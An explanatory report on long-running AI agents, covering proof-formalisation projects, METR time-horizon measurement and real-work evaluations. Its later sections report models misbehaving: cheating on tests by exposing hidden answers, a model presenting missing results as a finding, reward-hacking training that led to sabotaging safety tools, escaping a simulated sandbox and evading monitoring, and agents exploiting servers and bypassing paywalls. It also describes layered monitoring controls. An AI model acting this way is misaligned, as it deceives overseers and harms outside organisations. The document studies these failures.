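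A long run also needs a better stopping rule than that of the basic agent loop, which ends at the first message without a tool call. That rule is risky over several days, because the model may stop early or wrongly announce that it has finished. In FormaTheoria, such a message starts checks instead. For a proof, the harness checks that the whole project still compiles, that the agent hasn't changed any existing theorem and that the proof doesn't rely on new assumptions. If a check fails, the harness adds the reason to the context and the agent carries on.

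Translations also go to the reviewing agent. In a trial with ten definitions and theorems, six translations were correct without review, nine with review, and all ten after the researchers had another agent improve the reviewer's checklist. The sample is small, but the four incorrect translations without review show why a model's own claim to have finished isn't enough.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

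Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalising it in Lean requires writing out every step a human reader would fill in, including the earlier results Wiles relied on. Mathematicians expected this to take years.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and wrote about 6 billion output tokens, enough to fill K2 Thinking's context window more than 23,000 times. The finished proof contains 29,500 theorems, so the agents wrote an average of about 200,000 tokens per theorem.

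The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. A larger context window would probably not have solved this, because each agent's context mainly contains its own history. An agent could have its full history in context and still have no record that another agent had finished the lemma it was about to start. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts.

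The project recovered when the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform on which many agents can work on the same proof. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why having agents edit shared files doesn't work well. A change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, and agents working on connected parts interfere with each other.

Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof, and nobody can change a statement after publication. Suppose an agent can't prove theorem T directly, but can prove that it follows from two simpler statements, A and B. The agent submits that argument, and the platform links T to A and B in a graph. It also lists whichever of A and B are still unproved, so other agents can work on them at the same time. Once both are proved, the platform marks T as proved.

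An agent that takes on A needs the statement, its description and the results the agent can use, but not the project's history. The graph replaces a memory too large for any single agent to hold. Agents could also search the descriptions for results to reuse.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics or Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. For example, Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who led the work, told the agents that one part of the argument should be finished soon. The agents also built on earlier human work, including Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, and 106 files adapted from two other projects.

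The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves. Other agents usually checked whether each statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, because an agent could otherwise spend hours on a false one. On day 9, a check found a false statement at about 10:10 a.m., and the agents corrected it and finished that branch of the proof by 12:54. On day 11, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued in general terms about a case it should have calculated. A second reviewer did the calculation and found a counterexample.

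The agents' notes were less reliable than the graph. On the morning of day 5, the shared plan still gave an estimate of one to three weeks for a major part of the proof, which the agents finished that evening. On day 10, an agent spent just over two hours on a step that another had expected to take weeks. A proof the first agent had written days earlier already contained most of the difficult part, but nobody had recognised that it could be used there.

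Prove2Me checked each proof on the assumption that the statements below it in the tree were true. In principle, two statements could each have a valid proof that relied on the other, which would leave neither established. After the platform marked the theorem as proved, the team therefore recompiled every proof outside the platform and built the whole tree as a single Lean project. Two independent checking tools also accepted the result.

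### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second formalisation. Anthropic wanted to find out whether agents could do the job without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The team had 1,000 agents, all using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first team, or about 2 billion, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

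Instead of Prove2Me, each agent had general tools: a shell, a file editor, Lean, and a branch of a shared code repository. Agents submitted finished proofs to the main branch, where a grader checked them. They coordinated through a Postgres database, where they claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work. Such a database can prevent two agents from claiming the same task at the same moment. Anthropic also chose it because Claude had already learned SQL, the language for querying such databases, in training.

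One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The prompt made the lead responsible for dividing the problem and handing out the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead about anything they didn't understand. No researcher steered the work, but the harness automatically sent the lead 19 reminders during the run, which stated the time left and urged it to continue.

The team also had a considerable head start. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the final theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions used in them, and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route. It also supplied 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. These were a tiny share of the first proof's 29,500 theorems, but some lemmas are far harder than others, so it's hard to tell from their number how much work they saved. The milestones may have helped even more, because they showed the team where to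 divide the problem.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the run in its introduction as having "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours". That is accurate, but it doesn't mean that the new model was nine times as fast at the same task, because the second team also had far more agents, a different harness and the milestones, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. The run is good evidence that 1,000 agents can coordinate with ordinary tools once they have a good outline, but weaker evidence that they could have produced the outline themselves.

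When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the larger team, it gave each agent a sandbox on a separate lightweight virtual machine.

These sandboxes were also part of the safety controls. They had no internet access, and their only outside connection was to a gateway that passed requests to the model, the code repository and the database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Martin argues that no single layer is enough to contain a team of agents. The sandbox limits what a harmful command can reach, the classifier can stop the command, and the monitor can find a problem that the classifier missed. This is harder than monitoring a single agent in ordinary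 use, because a person couldn't have approved each command from 1,000 agents.

### Two projects on finite simple groups

Other teams have taken on an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of every finite group. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

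Axiom Math, a company that applies AI to mathematics, formalised the whole proof in 24 days, though the run was not strictly unattended. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that its engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents", which suggests closer supervision than in either Fermat run. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues write in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents began with a blueprint from the team. The project lists 31 contributors, eight of them for their mathematical work. The team also found 34 notable points where the published proof needed correction or a different argument, and consulted experts in the field about its list of errors.

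FormaTheoria has formalised several major parts of the same classification in about seven months. Its researchers supplied three sources, and the system found 12 more by following references. Those 12 made up about two-thirds of the pages it consulted. When agents couldn't settle an ambiguity or repair a conflict between sources, the system stopped and passed the case to a person, who could edit the Lean code or give new instructions. The seven months are the length of the project, so the 9.17-day run is a better measure of how long the system worked continuously.

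The table sets the four projects side by side.

| Project | Time | Lines of Lean | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | 11 days | 13 million | Wrote the final statement and occasionally set priorities |
| Fermat, second run | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | Supplied 60 statements, definitions, a sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas |
| Axiom | 24 days | 43.1 million | Wrote a blueprint and directed the agents |
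| FormaTheoria | About 7 months | 994,000 | Supplied three sources and handled unresolved cases |

Code length is a poor measure of how much mathematics a project covered. The second Fermat team proved the same theorem as the first with a seventh of the code.

Long runs don't always require a large company's computing budget. In a small experiment at Anthropic, researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

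### Why proofs suit long runs

All of these projects had a checker that could accept or reject each proof without a person. If a proof fails, Lean reports where, and the agent can try again immediately. If it passes, the agent can use the result for the rest of the project. Because Lean rejects faulty proofs, it limits the build-up of errors that makes long tasks unreliable. In an ordinary project, an undetected mistake on the second day might undermine everything that follows.

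Reliable checks also reduce how much an agent has to remember. In the first Fermat run, one agent wrote a 7,300-line proof of a single theorem. Any other agent could then use the theorem after reading its statement, without reading the proof or knowing which agent had written it. With ordinary research notes, an agent would have to trust the earlier work or go through it again, and going through it again would take up context and could introduce new mistakes. Checks therefore make it much safer to divide work among hundreds of agents.

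They also let people concentrate on a small part of the result. On Prove2Me, the person who proposes a project normally has to confirm its main theorem, definitions and milestones one by one, while agents can add other lemmas freely. To help people who can't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original text translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics. The person then compares the translation with the original.

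That human check matters because Lean can confirm a proof but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the original mathematics. The danger is small for Fermat's Last Theorem because the final statement is short and one of the checking tools confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib. A badly worded intermediate lemma could waste effort but couldn't make a false final theorem pass. The classification is harder to check because its statement refers to 26 exceptional groups and many infinite families, each of which needs a correct definition.

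Most work has no checker this strict. A software test suite covers only the cases its developers thought of, and a market report or legal opinion may have no automatic check at all. These projects show that agents can sustain days of work when a program can verify every step, but they are much weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

Even in mathematics, agents can pass every check and still produce a result that is poor in other ways. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the first Fermat proof. Claude found that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The proof was also fragile. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs.

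## How reliability changes with the length of a task

Without a checker as strict as Lean, errors can build up over a long run. The simplest way to estimate the risk is to assume that a task has n independent steps and that the model gets each one right with probability p. If one error ruins the task, the chance of success is pⁿ. Over 300 tool calls, the top of the range that Moonshot claims for K2 Thinking, a model that gets 99% of its steps right would finish about 5% of tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right would finish about 74%. An even chance of finishing requires about 99.77%.

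The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p,

which gives 69 steps at 99%, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage. On a test of single steps, a rise from 99% to 99.9% looks like the tail end of progress, yet it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue on these grounds that short benchmarks can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

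The formula is wrong for real agents, though, because they correct some of their errors and because some errors make others more likely.

### Recovery and self-conditioning

In the accounting example, the model's first edit broke the yearly total, and the tests let it find and fix the damage. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of finishing a 300-step task is then 74%, compared with 5% if it repaired none, even though it makes errors just as often.

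Recovery from mistakes does seem to have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, compares a sample of failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and by a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much more often, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback, presumably because they can't fix an error they see no sign of.

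Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge that a long task required, to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. The models still failed when simple tasks became longer, partly because a model was more likely to make a mistake when its context contained its own earlier mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. The length of the context alone did not explain the failures.

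Suppose, for illustration, that an agent errs on 1% of steps while its record is clean and on 5% once the record contains an error. If its first error comes at step 100 of 300, it will make about 10 more in the remaining 200 steps, compared with about 2 at the original rate.

Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning, but thinking before answering reduced it and let models carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. This may be one reason K2 Thinking can sustain longer runs than K2, though nobody has compared the two in this way. Starting a fresh session from written notes may also help, since the new context doesn't contain the old errors unless someone copied them into the notes. However, the experiments deliberately isolated execution, so they show that self-conditioning exists but not how much it contributes to failures in ordinary work, where an agent can run tests and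 revise its plan.

### How METR measures time horizons

To measure how success falls with length in practice, researchers need tasks of known length. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them as they finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses an expert's estimate.

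An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers rescore any runs in which it cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

S(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

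*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. The curve through those two points has a β of about 0.81. It predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 94% of tasks that take a person five minutes and 27% of tasks that take a person eight hours. Kwa and colleagues had found similarly shallow curves earlier that year, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

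Neither a 50% nor an 80% success rate is very reassuring for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended. A 99% horizon would be more useful, but METR doesn't report one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have risen together so far.

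### The half-life analysis

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It carries the step-by-step model over to tasks that don't divide neatly into steps. Suppose that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that the task would take a person. In survival analysis, which deals with how long things last before they fail, this risk is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls exponentially:

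S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h then works like a radioactive half-life, except that it is measured in the time a human would take to do the task. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks.

Under the model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon should reach a given length about 11 months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about three and a half years after.

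The half-life model doesn't fit GPT-5 very well. A half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. The relative difference grows at higher reliability. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about two minutes under the half-life model and about half a minute under METR's curve, so an estimate of when agents will reach 99% reliability depends heavily on which curve is right.

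Ord has since changed his mind. In a 2026 passage that Zhao quotes, he writes that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the hazard declines as a task goes on. He was responding to analyses that fitted a more flexible curve, called a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls with time if κ is below 1. According to Zhao, an analysis by Hamilton (2026) put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, lowering κ from 1 to 0.7 would raise the success rate on eight-hour tasks from 6% to 16% but reduce it on half-hour tasks from 84% to 77%.

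Zhao argues that the curve doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail after the first few hours, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The hazard can appear to fall across a mix of tasks even when it is constant within each one. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are familiar, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are unfamiliar, with a half-life of one hour. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds at 92% of the familiar ones and 50% of the unfamiliar ones, or 71% overall. The single half-life that fits 71% is about two hours, which predicts 6% success on eight-hour tasks. The actual figure is 25%, nearly all of it from familiar tasks.

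Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with a β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of this kind. The same curve could also come from tasks in which the hazard rises as the agent goes on. More tasks and better fits wouldn't tell us which is true, since both would produce exactly the same curve.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Running the same task several times can help separate these possibilities. It also shows whether an agent that has done a job once will do it again.

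Pass@k, the measure that Yue and colleagues used to look for new abilities, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Someone who relies on an agent for repeated work needs to know the probability that all k attempts succeed, often written pass^k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass^k equals p^k.

An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts will succeed at least once in eight attempts 99.9% of the time, but it will succeed in all eight only 1.7% of the time. A demonstration that shows the best of eight attempts is therefore very weak evidence of reliability.

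An agent can also average 60% across many tasks by always completing six out of ten and never completing the other four. Extra attempts don't help such an agent with the four it fails, but it can be relied on to complete the other six.

Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each result had been a coin toss, with six runs per task, GPT-5 would have succeeded every time on about 2% of the tasks and failed every time on another 2%. Across all of METR's data, every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of runs, according to a 2026 analysis that Zhao cites, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

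People who give agents the same type of work repeatedly can learn a lot from a few trials about whether an agent can do it. An agent that succeeds in those trials is more likely to succeed at the task again than its average success rate would suggest. Retrying is less likely to get an agent past a hard task, because an agent that has failed once will probably fail again.

Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao reports, measured how much an agent's time horizon shrinks when it must succeed repeatedly. Averaged over the models in METR's data, the task length at which an agent had an even chance of succeeding in all of four attempts was shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon by a factor of 2.33 on METR's older set of tasks and 2.39 on the newer set. At these ratios, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have an even chance of four straight successes on tasks of about five hours.

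The same ratio is relevant to the half-life dispute. If the hazard is constant, surviving four one-hour runs of a task is as hard as surviving a single four-hour run, so the horizon for four successes should be a quarter of the ordinary one. It is actually more than two-fifths. In Zhao's model, which allows for differences in difficulty between tasks, the ratio would mean that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded in 2026.

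The inference also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a task that ends after one hour. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments, with the analysis fixed in advance. He gave two open reasoning models a synthetic task whose steps a program could check, at one length and at twice that length, and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time.

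The largest part of the effect came from longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for one of the models. So even steps that a model can do may become harder when they belong to a longer task. The experiments used generated tasks and no tools, so they don't show how much this matters in METR's tasks. But they undermine any claim that an agent becomes either more or less likely to fail as it works. METR's curve can still predict average success on tasks of a given length, but a manager can't use it to decide whether an agent that has worked for three hours needs closer attention than one that has just started.

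### From one hour to a working week

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour. In January 2026, METR recalculated its estimates for 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes an increase in the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

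| Model | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

When METR switched to new tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones, which means that a model's measured horizon depends partly on the tasks used.

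The intervals for the best models are wide because there are few long tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest. The problem was worse for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the model completed nearly all the tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to locate the point where success drops to half. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the number literally. In May 2026, on the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

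METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months.

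A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year, compared with about three at the old doubling time of seven months. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, a year of growth at the faster rate would lead to about 54 hours, so the reported horizon of a working week is roughly in line with the reported rate. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

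The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes the tasks look easier for people than they are. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be ruled out from the public data.

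Progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using results from 26 models on 228 tasks, Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises steadily after that. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, the recent gains are more impressive than the same multiples were in 2023.

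A model with a time horizon of one working week would fail about half of the week-long tasks in METR's set, so a time horizon is not the length of time a person can safely leave a model alone. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could work for 11 days because Lean rejected their faulty proofs along the way. How long someone can leave an agent alone depends mostly on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it, and METR's horizon measures neither.

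### Work that needs judgment

METR's tasks have traditionally been self-contained, with instructions that a newcomer could follow and results that a program could score. The people it times also start without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, who would be slower than an experienced colleague. Most jobs are messier, and agents performed substantially worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of only running automatic checks.

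The November update therefore included work that calls for judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are rather specialised, and the researchers may have high standards for evaluations in their own field. Still, the results fit the way developers train these models. Outcome rewards work best where a checker can judge the result quickly, and no program can determine whether a new evaluation is worth running.

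In its November 2026 round of testing, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capabilities.

Epoch had run an earlier round of tests in October. It used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results against rubrics based on what it would require of its human staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work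 on every task if a person had submitted it.

Failures compound across a report's criteria as they do across the steps of a long task. If a report has to meet ten independent criteria and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per criterion, it would meet all ten only 60% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models mostly met the easier ones. For instance, the models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

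One failure in the October round is particularly relevant to unattended work. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Nothing crashed and no test failed, and the agent could not recover from the error because it never detected it. A reader who saw only the final report could have believed the conclusion, and any later work based on it would have been wrong too.

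Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but its chart was so crowded that the point was unclear, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

The choice of tasks makes the models look worse than a sample of all Epoch's work would. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always be ones they fail. The results are good evidence that the leading models can't yet do these jobs without someone to check and correct them, but they don't measure how much of Epoch's work AI could do.

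The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring the share of work that AI agents can do. It uses paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, against 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Developers have released stronger models since. The rate is rising quickly but is still far below what a reader might expect from models that succeed half the time on a week's worth of software work.

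Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated this difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because Naam had to estimate the METR horizons from scores on a different index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. The direction of the difference is more believable, since it agrees with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks and with Epoch's results.

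## How unattended runs go wrong

When a run crashes or stops halfway, the person who started it can see that it failed. Other failures look like success, or do damage during the run. An agent may trick the checker, do things nobody asked for, repeat an action that keeps failing, or lose track of its goal and report work it never did.

Training with outcome rewards could encourage all of these failures, because the reward depends only on what the checker examines. If the checker looks only at the final answer, the model loses no reward by breaking a rule to get it, making many pointless calls, or inventing a result that passes for a real one. There is good evidence that training has this effect for some of these failures, but little for others.

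### Exploiting the checker

In the accounting example, the model could have edited the test for the yearly total to expect the wrong number. Every test would then have passed, and a harness that checked only the test results would have recorded a success. This is reward hacking, and it has become common enough to interfere with measuring what models can do.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on its ReAct harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

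METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

For example, suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it properly twice, failing three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first two counts and within it under the third. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of METR's long tasks.

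METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have done the task properly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also warns that the prompt and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

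### How cheating spreads in training

METR tested a finished model, so its results can't show where the cheating came from, but developers can look at training directly. When a model finds a trick that passes the checker, the attempt earns the same reward as a proper solution, and training makes the model more likely to use the trick again.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic caught Claude Mythos Preview picking up unintended habits in February 2026 and undid three days of its reinforcement learning. The model had started adding notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The habit had apparently spread from other training tasks that did mention one. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

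A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an experiment in which researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

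One mitigation was to tell the model during training that it was acceptable to exploit the checker, which the paper calls inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating mostly stopped spreading to other misbehaviour. A likely explanation is that cheating against instructions also teaches a model to break rules in general, while permission removes that lesson because no rule is broken. The method doesn't make the model's work on the tasks more trustworthy, so developers still have to fix the checkers.

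Anthropic ran a larger test of the same idea in August 2026. It trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable, then put the model into simulations based partly on recent security incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations. It also tampered with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring to cheat. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

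The comparison with the earlier version makes this good evidence that training on exploitable environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because another language model simulated all the tool calls and Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws. The model therefore encountered far more flaws than it would in ordinary training, though ordinary training has some too. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of them for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic hypothesises that the remaining flaws contributed to real incidents.

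### Going beyond what was asked

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a review of things its models had done on real websites during evaluations and internal work. The company found the cases in a review that it had begun in July, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

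- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in the model's own web tool

Most of these cases began with an ordinary obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a statistics project for an Anthropic researcher and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic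 notified each of them, briefed the White House and said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

The company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Outcome rewards could teach this. Suppose a training task requires data behind a paywall. Seven of eight attempts stop and report the problem, and one finds a way around the paywall. If only the answer is graded, the seven score 0 and the other scores 1. Under GRPO, the workaround then gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest report gets −0.38, so training discourages stopping to report the problem, which most people would want.

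This makes impossible tasks especially harmful in training. Anthropic reports that environments contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour when a model can't solve them without cheating, or can easily cheat in them. The reviews of Agent World Model showed that impossible tasks aren't rare. A checker can penalise workarounds, as Lyu and colleagues' did when a model broke a stated prohibition, but only if the person who writes it foresees them.

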